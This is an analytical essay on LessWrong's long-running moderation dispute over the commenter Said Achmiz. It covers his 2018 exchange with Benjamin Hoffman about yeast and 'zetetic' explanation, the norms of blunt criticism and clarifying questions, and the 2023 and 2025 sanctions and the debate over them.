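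## Writing and answering blunt criticism

An author who doesn't ban a harsh critic still has to decide how to answer him. Oliver Habryka and Zack M. Davis have both analysed a 2018 exchange in which Said Achmiz criticized a post by Benjamin Hoffman. They agree on what Achmiz wrote but disagree about almost everything else in the exchange.

### Two quotations and "Hm."

In *Zetetic Explanation* (2018), Hoffman, a long-standing LessWrong writer, proposed the word "zetetic", from the Greek for seeking, for explanations that also show how someone could have found the thing out. His main example was yeast. Microbes feed on the energy that plants store in their seeds. People probably noticed that wet flour tasted better and was easier to digest if they left it for a day or two before cooking, and later that a piece of old dough would start a new batch. In the nineteenth century, researchers isolated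 the yeast, which let bakeries make bread to a schedule. Hoffman thought many people now knew bread-making only as a recipe for products from a shop, and that an explanation like his would encourage them to investigate for themselves.

He complained that teachers often give people technical language with no connection to the ordinary ways they navigate their lives, and that his high-school chemistry had nothing to do with the skills people use in time-travel or Robinson Crusoe stories. Achmiz quoted the two passages together and added "Hm."

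Hoffman asked what Achmiz thought he had meant. Achmiz said he had assumed Hoffman meant what he wrote, but that it seemed contradictory. He objected that time travel isn't real and Crusoe is fictional, so the skills in those stories mostly don't resemble the ones people use in ordinary life. He thought the yeast example had the same fault.

Hoffman replied that such stories assume that anyone who really knows about a thing can recreate it from scratch. He said his mother couldn't have done that with what she learned at school, but his explanation told her the crucial fact that yeast is already on the flour. Achmiz answered that the explanation was "definitely, definitely not adequate". He said Hoffman could deceive himself about this because he had never had to recreate supermarket yeast and only needed to write something fun to read.

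A bystander asked Achmiz why the explanation was inadequate and what this had to do with the subject of the post. Hoffman said he had been explaining what yeast does in bread, not how modern industry uses it. Achmiz then gave his fullest answer, asking for recipes for challah, black bread, brioche and pizza dough that gave indistinguishable results without store-bought yeast. He also asked whether Hoffman could explain, without consulting Wikipedia, why dough should rise at all, what the other two common ways of raising it were, and whether they would work for bread.

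His main argument was that Hoffman had confused two kinds of explanation. One builds a unified picture of the world, which takes enormous effort and is hard to check. The other teaches people to do something specific, such as making vanilla extract. He thought combining them gave readers a feeling of insight but nothing they could use.

Hoffman asked why he should care whether the bread was indistinguishable. As an example of what readers could now do, he suggested making hard cider from nothing but fresh apples. Achmiz searched the post for "cider" and "apples", found neither, and linked to instructions that called for brewing yeast. Hoffman asked where Achmiz thought commercial yeast came from. Achmiz repeated Hoffman's joke about a mysterious priesthood in laboratories and factories, and invited him to write a post about making equally good yeast at home. Hoffman said Achmiz seemed to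 be trying to misunderstand him and being sarcastic about it. He said he wouldn't engage further.

Hoffman later told Achmiz that he didn't object to high standards. He would have been happy to answer a comment saying that one of his claims contradicted another, because he could have explained what he meant. But he said Achmiz had insulted him, hinted at objections, exaggerated his claims and asked him to prove the exaggerated versions. Hoffman announced that he was switching to the "Reign of Terror" moderation style and would delete such comments in future. He later added that he hadn't done so and was still unsure whether he should, because mistakes seemed likely to do harm.

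### What Habryka and Davis make of it

In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Habryka uses this thread as an example of Achmiz's worst behavior. He fears that LessWrong could drift into what he calls the "sneer attractor", a culture in which people tear things down without saying what is wrong with them. Each reader can then supply their own complaint, so critics seem to agree even when they don't. He grants that Achmiz's comments were milder than those on sites devoted to mockery, and that Achmiz explained himself when asked. But he thinks Achmiz then refused to do much of the thinking, until Hoffman ran out of energy.

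In *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"*, Davis admits that "Hm." was elliptical but still calls it an on-topic, substantive criticism, because Hoffman had used fantasy fiction to represent good teaching of real skills. He can't see what social norm the comment accused Hoffman of breaking, unless there is a norm against writing posts that people can criticize. "Arguing is not a punishment!" he writes. He also objects that Habryka describes Achmiz as dismissing Hoffman's answers but doesn't consider whether they deserved to be dismissed.

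Davis is right that this matters. It is also hard to agree that Achmiz did little thinking. He wrote several long comments, and one reader wanted to see the comment about the two kinds of explanation as a separate post. Even Ben Pace, who publicly warned Achmiz over the thread, found the long criticism interesting and objected mainly to the three short comments before it.

But Davis also makes a mistake when he infers that users don't see misrepresentation of posts as a widespread problem. He bases this on the typical complaint Habryka reports, which doesn't accuse commenters of misrepresenting posts, but Hoffman did make that accusation. Hoffman had written about wild yeast and a simple sourdough, and Achmiz asked him for yeast as good as a factory's. Hoffman had claimed only that his explanation would make people competent to work with yeast, or at least give them an idea of how to learn.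 His cider example did leave him open to criticism, because the post never mentions cider or explains how to make it.

Seven years later the two men discussed it again under *Zetetic Explanation*. Hoffman restated the original objection in his own words and agreed that the stories were bad examples. He had used them because few books show people working out practical problems. Achmiz said they weren't examples at all, and that this had always been a central criticism.

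The comment "Hm." was a response to a real flaw, as Hoffman eventually agreed, but it was a poor way to tell him. Achmiz explained his objection only in a later comment, and Hoffman admitted during the original argument that he naturally became defensive when someone rudely told him he was talking nonsense.

### How a thread escalates

Habryka thinks arguments with Achmiz usually follow the same course:

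1. The critic's first comment seems to accuse the author of breaking a norm, or asks an innocent-looking question that will make the author look negligent if it goes unanswered.
2. The author writes a long reply.
3. The critic calls the reply insufficient or confused, or says it proves his point.
4. The author tries again, and the critic hints that the failure to answer properly confirms his judgement.
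5. Somebody asks what standard the critic is using to judge the author.
6. The critic denies judging anyone and says he is only discussing the subject.
7. The author gives up, feeling that a lot of people on LessWrong hate them, and probably doesn't post again.

In worse cases, someone complains to the moderators, who feel nearly as powerless as the author. The author's post may also draw more than 100 comments about whether moderators should ever ban anyone.

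Votes can make this worse. Readers rarely downvote a question or a first criticism, so the critic starts with a good score. Habryka guesses that deeper in the thread, only the moderators and a few very active users with an interest in Achmiz are still voting. If the moderators don't vote, he says, the critic's replies gain karma and the author's lose it. If they do, scores swing sharply because everyone involved has powerful votes.

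The Hoffman thread fits the first four steps of Habryka's list well, but the last two badly. Achmiz openly called the explanation inadequate instead of hiding his judgement, and Hoffman withdrew from the argument but kept writing on the site. The list is best read as a description of how these threads feel to an author, drawn from years of complaints. Someone would have to go through a sample of Achmiz's threads to find out how often they reach the last step.

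### Clarifying questions

Achmiz often begins by asking for a definition, an example or a missing step. Davis values this highly because, he says, most people claim to understand things they couldn't paraphrase, to avoid interrupting or looking foolish. Achmiz doesn't mind looking foolish, so he asks. Davis sometimes finds it odd that Achmiz wants a detail he could have filled in himself, but is usually happy to supply it. When Davis can't, he takes that as a warning that he understood the subject less well than he thought.

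Davis once spent months on a post and was disappointed when readers misunderstood its conclusion. He emailed Achmiz to explain what he had meant. Achmiz found both the explanation and Davis's rewrite of it unclear, and pointed out where an analogy Davis liked broke down. Davis eventually cut the analogy. He thinks the new passage is duller but much clearer, and that most people would have told him what he wanted to hear.

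This is good evidence that Achmiz's persistence can help a writer. But Davis had asked for the criticism, got it from a friend, and could revise in private, while Hoffman had to defend himself in front of readers who were voting on both sides.

Habryka also thinks clarifying questions can be healthy. In a mathematics seminar, someone may politely ask how the speaker got from one step to the next because they are confused or because they have found a hole in the proof, and the others can usually tell which from the person's voice. If someone keeps asking questions that the speaker easily answers, people will eventually ask them to interrupt less. Online, an author can't hear the critic's voice, and readers who come across one thread don't know what happened in the others.

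### Whether authors have to reply

In 2020 Achmiz wrote that there is "always an obligation by any author to respond" to simple requests for clarification, and that readers should conclude that an author who doesn't answer one is ignorant. He thought people who found it exhausting to deal with commenters shouldn't post on a discussion forum, and that treating such questions as optional showed an unacceptably low standard of intellectual honesty.

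He also denied that a clarifying question was an attack. Normally, he said, somebody asks, the author answers, and the exchange ends there. The author might thank the person and add the missing definition to the post. He said that asking what a term means is a criticism only if the author can't answer. In 2023 he said that people could downvote and ignore him.

The moderators and some authors answered that no such general obligation exists. Habryka says this is close to a consensus on the site, but most authors have never read the discussion where people said so. He thinks an official statement would hardly help, because each new question from Achmiz would again make the author and readers feel that silence was an admission.

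Achmiz holds that authors may stay silent and that readers may draw conclusions from their silence, which is probably how to reconcile his remarks of 2020 and 2023. But silence is good evidence that an author has no answer only if authors who have one nearly always give it.

Suppose critics put a clarifying question to 100 authors. Eighty have a good answer and 20 don't, and 15 of those 20 stay silent.

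| Authors with a good answer who stay silent | All silent authors | Share of silent authors with no answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 80 | 19 | 79% |
| 40 of 80 | 55 | 27% |

A reader who thinks that a silent author has no answer will usually be right in the first case and wrong in the second. In the second case, the reader also learns little from the silence, because 20% of all the authors had no answer to begin with. Authors also stay silent because they are busy or dislike the way someone asked. A sarcastic critic therefore weakens the inference he wants readers to make, because he gives authors with good answers another reason not to reply.

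Some questions deserve more pressure than others. If someone asks the doctoral student which models she used to test her method for detecting deception, and she never says, readers should trust her results less whatever her reasons, because they can't check the results without knowing. Readers can infer almost nothing if she ignores a request to define "model" in a post for people who work on AI.

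### Whether strong criticism has to offend

Wei Dai doubts that a critic can be forceful without giving offence. He argues that people take offence when they lose status, and that strong criticism almost always implies someone deserves less status because they wrote something seriously wrong or hold a harmful belief. During the 2025 argument over author bans, he asked whether anyone had rewritten Achmiz's comment on Gordon Worley's post about religion to be just as strong without offending Worley, which he thought couldn't be done.

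"Hm." is an easier test, because Hoffman said what kind of comment he would have welcomed. Achmiz could have written, "You want explanations that connect with how people ordinarily live, but you judge your chemistry class by time-travel and Robinson Crusoe stories, which only show what writers imagine a resourceful person could do. Can you give a real case where someone used this kind of explanation to solve a practical problem?"

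The rewritten criticism is stronger than the original because it states the whole objection, so Hoffman doesn't have to guess at it. It might still sting, since it implies that his argument rests on fiction, and Dai is probably right that some of the sting can't be removed. But "Hm." also implied that the mistake was too obvious to need explaining, and the rewrite doesn't.

Achmiz did something similar in the same thread. The moderator Vaniver had described watching housemates struggle to mash potatoes with a fork, and showing them that a drinking glass worked better. Another user explained that potatoes are tough and that a glass is heavy enough to crush them. Achmiz called this "totally wrong". He said that people boil potatoes before mashing them, so they are already soft, and that the glass works because it has a wide, flat base that is easy to press down. As a test, he suggested imagining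 a fork with a lead core and a glass made of light plastic. He added that he didn't mean to come down hard on the user, and that there was no good reason to expect them to have avoided the mistake. He was as blunt as he had been with Hoffman, though this user had much less at stake.

People can also take offence when nobody has criticized them. Pace had promised to spend no more than two hours on the thread, and ended one comment by noting that he had used 30 minutes. Achmiz found this insulting. Pace said he hadn't meant it that way and would keep track of his time privately. Hoffman said he would have seen such a note as an effort to cooperate, and that Achmiz's reaction suggested that his sense of offence was at odds with good discussion. Years later Achmiz compared the note to a friend announcing that she would spend only an hour on your birthday cake. He thought people behaved like this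 towards their social inferiors, never their equals.

This supports Dai's view that offence is about status. But it also means that an offended author may be reacting to how a critic treated them, whatever the critic thought of the post, so an author who calls a comment insulting hasn't necessarily rejected the criticism.

Habryka is most concerned about veiled disdain. Another participant in the 2025 discussion illustrated the problem with Bob, who stops answering Alice's texts after she leaves him out of a party. No single unanswered text proves anything, but someone who knows that he used to reply the same day can see what is happening. Habryka borrows a rule from the economics of crime, that the penalty should exceed the offender's gain divided by the chance of being caught. If a veiled insult is worth 10 points to a critic and moderators catch one in five, the penalty must be more than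 50 points. For an open insult of the same value, which they always catch, a penalty of more than 10 is enough.

Davis objects that moderators punish disdain whether critics veil it or state it openly. Habryka would accept that they punish both, but the rule has a more serious weakness. Veiled disdain is hard to catch because it looks like an honest question, so moderators will sometimes punish honest questions by mistake. Harsher penalties make those mistakes more harmful, and the calculation behind the penalties doesn't account for them. Confused newcomers who ask several clumsy questions in a row are most at risk.

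### What a critic can do

The best advice for critics in the 2018 thread comes from Achmiz himself. He was arguing with a user who thought people should check what someone meant before attacking a claim that seemed obviously wrong. Achmiz thought that checking every time would waste too many messages, particularly when the other person had meant exactly what they wrote. He recommended three approaches:

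- If you are very sure what someone meant, say that it is wrong and why.
- If you are moderately sure, start with "Assuming you meant" and your reading of the claim, then give your objection.
- If you have little idea, just ask.

The second approach adds one clause to the criticism, and the author can correct a misunderstanding in the next reply. The comment "Hm." did none of these things. Achmiz was confident that he understood Hoffman, so by his own rule he should have stated the objection at once.

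A critic should also say how much a point matters. Achmiz believed that Hoffman's fictional examples undermined the whole post, while other readers thought he was only objecting to a bad illustration. If Achmiz had begun with his argument about the two kinds of explanation, Hoffman would have known that the yeast recipes weren't the main issue. When a point is minor, the critic can add "no need to reply" so that the author and everyone else know not to read anything into silence.

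Habryka's guideline is that commenters are partly responsible for what others read into their words. Occasional misreadings don't count, but if a substantial share of readers keep finding a meaning that the writer denies, and the misreading happens to help the writer in arguments, he expects the writer to do something about it. This is a reasonable demand on someone who has commented for years, but it would be unfair to a newcomer after one bad thread.

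### What an author can do

An author who gets a comment like "Hm." can ask what exactly is wrong and why it matters to the main argument. When the bystander asked Achmiz almost this question, Achmiz replied with his most useful comment. Hoffman had asked him to guess what the post meant, which gave him no reason to explain what was wrong with it.

If the critic's answer is worth having, the author can reply once and correct the post if necessary. Raymond Arnold thinks the first couple of comments Achmiz makes on a post are usually worthwhile, and that the damage comes from the long arguments afterwards. In 2023, he advised authors facing such arguments to strong-downvote the comment, say they won't engage, perhaps link to a fuller explanation, and move on.

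The announcement is the most useful part. An author who says "I've answered this above and don't plan to continue" shows readers that the silence is a choice, so they have less reason to take it as ignorance. The doctoral student's downvote takes off far fewer points than a veteran's. She may also want to save her strong downvote for bad comments, since a sharp question she can't answer may be the most valuable one she gets.

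Announcing a withdrawal doesn't end the discussion. After Hoffman withdrew, other people kept arguing about yeast, potatoes and Achmiz's manners, and he soon returned to explain why he had left. Habryka doubts that most authors can comfortably ignore a critic whose comments other readers are upvoting. Authors who find this hard could write down the one objection worth keeping and return to it when the thread is quiet. In the later exchange, Hoffman said that if he were writing the post again, he would clearly separate the stories from his real examples, and might make that distinction his main point.

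## Dealing with a persistent critic

An author who withdraws can end one argument, but the critic can start another under somebody else's post. Moderators then have to decide what to do about the critic, which is hard if none of the comments is bad enough to punish on its own. In 2023 Raymond Arnold described the problem with a scale from 0 to 10, on which moderators punish behaviour rated 3 or higher. A user whose comments keep rating 2.5 or 2.9 does a lot of damage over time, but whenever somebody complains, people look at the latest comment and dismiss the complaint. Anyone who wants to be taken seriously has to do something that looks out of proportion, and by then is usually too upset to do it well.

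Arnold had Said Achmiz in mind, the user who had drawn the most complaints since the relaunch. The team spent about eight years deciding what to do about him. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Oliver Habryka lists four long threads along the way:

| When | What people were arguing about | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Ben Pace's warning to Achmiz | 32,000 words |
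| About six years before the ban, over New Year | Whether Achmiz's style was bad for the site | 35,000 words |
| 2023 | Arnold's judgement on Achmiz and Duncan Sabien | 64,000 words |
| Mid-2025 | Whether authors should be able to ban commenters | 61,000 words |

They total about 192,000 words, or about 13 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Habryka says he also spent around 100 hours almost every year trying to teach Achmiz to comment in a way Habryka considered good.

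### The first warnings

Achmiz received one early warning after a comment about Double Crux, a technique in which two people who disagree look for the fact that would change both their minds. Somebody had asked why it hadn't become more popular, and Achmiz answered that its origin at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that taught reasoning skills, counted against it. A moderator told him that adding "I think that" or "for me" would have avoided much of the friction. Achmiz pointed out that his comment already began with "My take".

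Zack M. Davis, a friend of Achmiz, calls this the first warning Achmiz received on the relaunched site. It may therefore be the warning from the moderator Elizabeth that led to the ultimatum around 2017. Achmiz replied that he would rather stop taking part than change, but he stayed.

In 2018, after the argument under Benjamin Hoffman's post about yeast and explanation, the team again considered banning Achmiz. Pace chose an official warning instead. The team would suspend Achmiz for a month if another writer had a long exchange with him in which Achmiz demanded a lot of interpretive labour (the work of figuring out what someone means) and did little himself.

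Pace's reason was that a forum needed both people who produced ideas and a good way of testing them, and the new LessWrong didn't yet have enough of either. The team promised to build a better way to test ideas. Pace feared that until then, criticism that felt this aggressive would drive off the writers before there was much to test. He told Achmiz that there was a place for the culture Achmiz wanted, but that it wasn't LessWrong.

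Arnold recalled that the warning worked for a couple of years and then perhaps wore off, though he wasn't sure. Over New Year, Habryka did most of the arguing in the next long dispute, writing about 40 comments to try to persuade Achmiz that his style was corroding the site. Habryka records no sanction afterwards.

Arnold later summarized these talks as the same conversation repeated. The moderators would ask Achmiz whether he could change his style at all, and he would say no, but offer to stop commenting in particular ways if they gave him specific rules. Arnold considered him law-abiding and honourable about this. The team never managed to write a rule that covered what bothered them, so Achmiz could obey every instruction and still draw more complaints than any other user.

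### The verdict of 2023

In spring 2023 a conflict between Achmiz and Duncan Sabien spread across many posts. Sabien called asking for an example a core, prosocial move, but he objected when more than 85% of a person's contributions consisted of asking other people to do the work. He published *Killing Socrates*, an essay against this kind of critic. Arnold thought it was a thinly veiled attempt to build momentum against Achmiz, who couldn't reply under the post because Sabien had blocked him.

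Arnold decided not to settle which of the two users was more to blame. Based on the latest quarrel alone, he might have banned one or both for a week. But he thought both were probably among the five most complained-about users since the relaunch, and the team had already spent hundreds of hours on them. He compared them to people trying hard to be good citizens of a different country. Each had a firm idea of what LessWrong should be and pursued it as far as the rules allowed, but the team had written the rules for people who break one by accident on a bad day.

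The preliminary verdict temporarily banned both men from the site. Each could write two more comments about the verdict and then negotiate privately. To return, they had three options:

- credibly promise a significant change in behaviour;
- accept a technical limit that would work whether or not they changed;
- stop commenting on other people's posts, while still writing their own posts and shortform notes.

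Arnold considered several technical limits for Achmiz. He wanted to allow three comments on a post and then more if nothing went wrong, but this would have taken too much programming for one or two users. He also considered showing a warning to authors who had repeatedly downvoted Achmiz. The team finally limited Achmiz to three comments per post per week for three months. Habryka's history of the case doesn't record what the team agreed with Sabien, and an appendix heading misdates Arnold's 2023 comments to 2022.

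Davis condemned the restrictions and asked why authors who disliked Achmiz's comments couldn't simply ban him from their posts. Another user argued that the two men were only the most accomplished voices in a conflict that hadn't started with them, and that silencing them wouldn't resolve it.

According to Habryka, Achmiz behaved better for a few months, then went back to calling for other users to censure authors who had banned him. Habryka describes the 2023 limit as a response to that behaviour. In the verdict, Arnold gave the broader reason that Achmiz got into protracted arguments and left authors feeling he had missed the point. A cap on comments per post is a sensible remedy for long arguments, but it does much less about what a critic says elsewhere about authors who have banned him.

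### The three-year ban

The last thread began in mid-2025, after an author banned Achmiz from his posts. Habryka says that Achmiz and others then called the author a coward on Achmiz's shortform. By July the moderators were asking people what they thought of banning Achmiz from the whole site, and in August Habryka banned him for three years.

He had considered putting a permanent notice on Achmiz's profile warning of the user's long history of heckling questions. He rejected the idea because he thought it would prolong the hostility and that many people would find it cruel.

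Habryka didn't use the site's software to enforce the ban, because he trusted Achmiz not to post or vote. For two weeks Achmiz could still reply under one comment set aside for him, and Habryka would attach to the announcement anything Achmiz sent him within ten days. Habryka would spend at most ten hours on other people's replies. After that, he wrote, the decision would stand. He asked anyone who wanted to leave over it to say so loudly instead of drifting away.

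### Why Habryka did it

Habryka fears a culture of sneering, but he also fears what he calls the "LinkedIn attractor". In many professions, he says, people protect each other's reputations. He gives the example of a trial to find out which doctors in a hospital are most effective. The doctors band together and refuse to take part because the results would damage their unity. Patients would benefit from the results, but there are many of them and nobody negotiates for them.

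Habryka accepts that Achmiz helped protect LessWrong from this. To many users, Achmiz stood for the principle that nobody owns their reputation and that authors may not stop others from openly discussing their work. Habryka says he cares about that principle too, but he thinks Achmiz pushed the site towards sneering, and by 2025 this worried him more.

His account of the damage depends largely on his guess that answering a critical comment well takes about five times as long as writing it. If a critic spends 10 minutes asking the doctoral student two questions about her test for deception, she needs 50 minutes to answer them. Six such critics would take up five hours of her time. Among people who trust each other this is fine, because she can skip a question without anyone thinking less of her. Habryka compares a hostile critic to someone who shuts down a website by flooding it with requests,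 since the critic's method works however good the post is.

Davis replies that an honest author should be glad of the free checking, and that readers can downvote questions that aren't worth answering. He also says that readers already give good answers more karma than good questions, because they know answers take more work. The second point is fair, but the student still loses her five hours. The ratio of five is Habryka's impression. Anyone could check it by comparing the lengths of questions and answers in a sample of threads, though length is only a rough guide to time.

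Habryka complains that Achmiz hid his aggression by taking care to leave his questions ambiguous between curiosity and accusation. Habryka attributes this to either deep obliviousness or, more likely, strategy. Davis believes that Achmiz is simply polite, and keeps his low opinion of people to himself because he thinks insults don't belong on a civilized forum.

Even if Davis is right about the motive, Achmiz was hard to deal with because authors could sense a judgement they couldn't dispute. The commenter Jimmy, who took no position on the ban, blamed the site's own norms for this. He thought Achmiz was really telling Hoffman that he had made an error so basic that he didn't belong there. In Jimmy's view, the two men argued about yeast because neither could say this openly or argue about whether it was true.

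Habryka's reasons are also in tension with the team's earlier ones. In 2018 Pace worried that harsh critics might destroy a fragile new site. By 2023 Arnold considered the site more stable and was less worried that annoying commenters would kill it, yet the team imposed its harshest penalty two years later. Habryka can answer that milder remedies had failed by then and that the moderators were worn out. Those are good reasons to part with someone, but they differ from the earlier concern about the site's survival.

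### One man's judgement

Habryka doubted that a panel of judges would have enough at stake, but he had a great deal at stake himself, having argued with Achmiz for years. He later said he had seen enough of Achmiz's comments to make the same decision even if no prominent author had ever complained, which made him both the judge and the main witness.

Davis points out that Habryka says Achmiz refused to do much of the thinking in his argument with Hoffman, but at the time publicly called one of Achmiz's long comments there great. A private chat from 2018, which Hoffman later published, mostly explains the inconsistency. In it, Habryka told Hoffman that he liked that one comment and none of the others, and that on balance he would have preferred Achmiz not to comment at all.

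Habryka was probably right that a permanent court would take too many resources. But he could have asked three people outside the team to read 30 randomly chosen threads in which Achmiz took part and report how often the threads went the way Habryka describes. This would have taken them a few days, and he could still have made the final decision himself.

Anna Salamon, who used to run CFAR, defended his right to decide. She thought that after years of trouble and many attempts to fix it, moderators should be able to ban someone without naming a rule he broke, because a project like LessWrong does better when one team runs it on its own best judgement. On the separate question of whether Achmiz was to blame for the trouble, she disagreed with the team, but she gave its view a lot of weight because it had read far more of the threads.

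Davis accepted that her argument applied to choosing a database or decorating a hotel. He rejected it for expelling a long-standing member from a public forum, because he could easily imagine moderators abusing the power to remove people who question them.

### What it means for other users

Habryka expects little to change for anyone else. He says very few people make Achmiz's mistakes on anything like the same scale, though he has similar concerns about a few users. He thinks the most likely reason for another such ban would be someone deliberately taking over Achmiz's role.

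He drew three guidelines from the case. Under the first, commenters are partly responsible for what others regularly read into their words. He adds that moderators must be able to police the "vibe" of someone's comments without always showing which words create it, because they seldom have time to do so. This makes a warning hard to contest, because a user can't show that a moderator misread a sentence if the moderator hasn't identified one.

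The second is not to win arguments by attrition. Habryka observes that someone who has several free hours a day and seems polite can eventually win some concession almost anywhere. He thinks a user who comments a lot but, in the moderators' opinion, seldom adds anything valuable is probably doing more harm than good, especially if the comments try to prove that someone has done wrong. He makes an exception for pressing people on crucial questions they are avoiding. A critic and an author will often disagree about which questions those are.

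The third is that building things for the community makes a ban less likely. Achmiz built ReadTheSequences, a site for reading Yudkowsky's essays, helped to build GreaterWrong and contributed to the writer Gwern's website. In 2023 Pace credited him with doing more than anyone outside Lightcone and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to keep LessWrong and the Sequences alive. Habryka says that contributors get to be "a bit more of a dick, for longer", and that Achmiz's work raised the threshold for banning him very substantially.

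Habryka is unusually frank about giving Achmiz more leniency because of what he has built. He argues that a ban from LessWrong also makes it harder to take part in the wider community, which may need the person's other work. But this leniency burdens authors, since a blunt comment takes up as much of their time whoever wrote it. A newcomer who copied Achmiz's style without having built anything would be banned much sooner.

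### Whether author bans were enough

In *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"*, an 18,000-word critique from May 2026, Davis argues that the site already had a milder remedy, which was to let authors ban Achmiz from their own posts. Eight users had done so, and the software enforced those bans. Authors who wanted his comments, as Davis did, could still have them. Davis also thinks the team never tried the obvious step of telling authors about the feature. At least one reader of the critique who disliked Achmiz's comments hadn't known the feature existed.

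Habryka answers that Achmiz discouraged authors from using the feature by publicly condemning those who did. Davis went through Achmiz's comments on his shortform and found them all reasonable. In one, Achmiz noted that he could no longer reply in a discussion he had been part of. In another, he published a comment he had already written when he discovered the ban. When a moderator told him to stop examining another user's record of bans, he stopped.

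However, Davis's list omits the charge of cowardice, the most specific example Habryka gives. When another commenter raised it, Davis replied that he supported the ban feature but thought people should be free to use their own pages to criticize bans, as they can on Twitter. He thinks a forum that shields authors from such criticism distorts discussion more than one that only lets them control the comments on their own posts.

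Author bans also had a gap that neither man says much about. According to Davis, authors still need 2,000 karma to ban someone from a frontpage post. The doctoral student has 300, so she couldn't have banned Achmiz from her essay, though she is the kind of author the team most fears losing. Davis suggests in a footnote that the team could lower or drop the threshold, which would have been easy to try.

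Salamon also noted that an author might recognize the pattern only after spending hours on it, too late for a ban to help. She suggested banning Achmiz from everyone's posts by default and letting individual authors readmit him. The 2023 verdict had already offered him a similar option, which was to keep writing his own posts but not comment on other people's.

Her proposal would have protected newcomers while letting Davis keep his favourite critic. It wouldn't have prevented angry remarks on Achmiz's shortform, so the team would still have had to decide whether a few of those justified a site ban. Salamon suspected that moderators might worry about such remarks because readers who see a long dispute without following it may conclude that the author's claim is in doubt. Davis answered that authors have no right to control what readers conclude.

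### Whether the ban broke the site's principles

Davis's main complaint is that the ban contradicts Habryka's stated beliefs. Habryka says that people own their judgements of an author and that an author's anxiety is no reason to silence them, so Davis asks why anyone's distress at Achmiz's judgements should count against Achmiz.

The contradiction is real if Habryka meant the principle as a rule without exceptions. But he presented it as one of two things he was trying to protect, and someone who wants both open criticism and no sneering will sometimes have to compromise on one. He never says how much criticism he would give up, so readers can't tell whether he has kept to his own standard.

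Davis also recalls that when the team was reviving the site in 2017, Habryka quoted an essay by Salamon on the value of a single conversation that everyone in the community follows, where people can point out errors and expect an answer. Habryka defends having few checks on his power by saying that people can easily go elsewhere. Davis thinks the two positions are incompatible, because if LessWrong is meant to be the one place where the community talks, someone Habryka expels can't simply use another. Davis adds that Achmiz posted his first comment in 2010, five years before Habryka opened an account.

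This is Davis's best argument about legitimacy, and Salamon's position weakens it only slightly. She found her dealings with Achmiz clearly positive, and used to imagine him reading her drafts to check whether she was making sense, but she thought any realistic replacement for the current team would be worse.

Davis is less certain about why the team acted as it did. He suspects that critics are allowed to say harsh things if they also reassure the in-group that they are still on the same side, and that Achmiz never did so. He believes the complaint about hidden aggression is a rationalization, because open scorn gets people into trouble too. In July 2025, after Davis accused the team of pandering to "pathetic cry-bullying", Habryka told him that he would be banned if he used such language in other threads.

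Habryka denies that the issue was hurt feelings. He describes reading a comment that seems full of judgement, objecting to it, and being told that the judgement isn't there. Davis's own case is also hard to explain with his theory. In the critique he declares "extreme disdain" for the entire moderation team, and he published it on LessWrong and argued with Vaniver in the comments.

Hoffman, the author in the 2018 argument, also opposed the ban. In July 2025 he called Achmiz annoying, insulting and easily insulted, and said the comments he had seen were mostly demands for rigour with no sense of proportion. He didn't exactly think a ban would be wrong, but he called it stupid. He thought users who write foolish comments that flatter the consensus do more harm and are much more numerous. He also thought the site should first face its larger failures, including the failure of the political strategy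 behind AI safety, which he believed had helped to bring about OpenAI.

Habryka had some sympathy with this but didn't think it was relevant to the ban. He replied that even if a government is fighting unjust wars, people still want the police to do ordinary police work. That is a fair answer to the charge of misplaced priorities, but it doesn't address Hoffman's point about flattering comments. Moderation that starts from complaints has a real weakness here, because people complain about commenters who annoy them but rarely about those who are wrong in a way they like.

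### Trying to reopen the case

Habryka told users who disagreed with the ban that they could write a post about it. A user called Sting wrote one asking which top authors Achmiz had driven away. Habryka unlisted the post, so only people with the link could find it, and moved the question to a comment under his announcement. It had 48 karma from 19 votes.

He explained that internet arguments keep starting over because newcomers haven't read the earlier discussion. He had spent more than 60 hours on the announcement to avoid that, and feared that more posts would take him another 100. He also expected a better discussion where people could see the earlier answers. When Sting protested that the question met the standard for a personal blog post, he replied that the team fairly routinely merged and moved threads.

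In May 2026 Davis searched the site's database for other unlisted posts and, with help from a language model, sorted the 80 he found. They included test pages, mathematical appendices and posts that broke the rules on AI writing. None was an established user's post that moderators had unlisted against the author's wishes. The search would miss cases the team had handled in some other way, but it is better evidence than Habryka's recollection that such moves were routine.

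Davis asks readers to imagine moderators who announce the correct answer to a famous probability puzzle, then turn every post defending the other answer into a comment under their announcement. He says that readers would rightly be suspicious, and that a moderator's convenience is no reason to hide a post. Habryka agreed that others could discuss the ban without him replying. But he thought readers would take his silence as an admission, so he wanted new critics to mention how much time he had spent on the subject. Authors had told the team something similar about Achmiz's questions.

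The Sting episode was a mistake, though a limited one, since the question stayed on the site and Davis later published his much longer attack there. But an appeal against a moderator's decision needs to be easy to find, and Habryka moved this one to a place he had chosen, under his own account of events. He could have left the post where it was and added a link to his announcement at the top.

Habryka also compared Achmiz's conduct to contempt of court. He thought Achmiz had shown extreme contempt for the moderators, and that being a jerk to moderators is harmful because their energy is often what limits a forum. Davis answered that contempt of court means disobeying or disrupting a court, whatever someone thinks of the judge. By that standard Achmiz had done little wrong, since Habryka trusted him to observe the ban without software to enforce it.

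### Vaniver's defence

Vaniver, who handles complaints about the team and, according to Davis, sits on Lightcone's board, publicly defended the ban. A user appealing it would therefore have started with someone who already supported it.

In his reply to the ban, Achmiz objected to how Habryka had framed the dispute, and Vaniver agreed with him that the disagreement was about principles. Vaniver described a clash between an older LessWrong culture and a newer one. In the older culture, he said, showing that something gets in the way of information is almost enough to settle an argument. He thought people in the newer culture understood this concern but also weighed others, while Achmiz and Davis rarely saw the newer culture's criticism as legitimate. He proposed that the two sides part on good terms and use different websites.

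Davis objected that being able to describe both sides doesn't make someone right. A professor of comparative religion may explain Islam better than most atheists can, but that is no evidence against atheism. Vaniver partly agreed, replying that considering more things doesn't help if you give them the wrong weight. The real dispute was that Achmiz and Davis seemed to give no weight to some downsides that the team did count.

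Vaniver's main example was the Royal Society, a scientific society founded in London in the seventeenth century. He thought it succeeded partly because its members took manners seriously and tried to keep people coming to meetings and supplying data, though he admitted that he was relying mostly on one historian. Davis had supposed that the Society succeeded because of the experimental method, and pointed to its motto, which tells members to take nobody's word for anything. Davis also said he wasn't a specialist.

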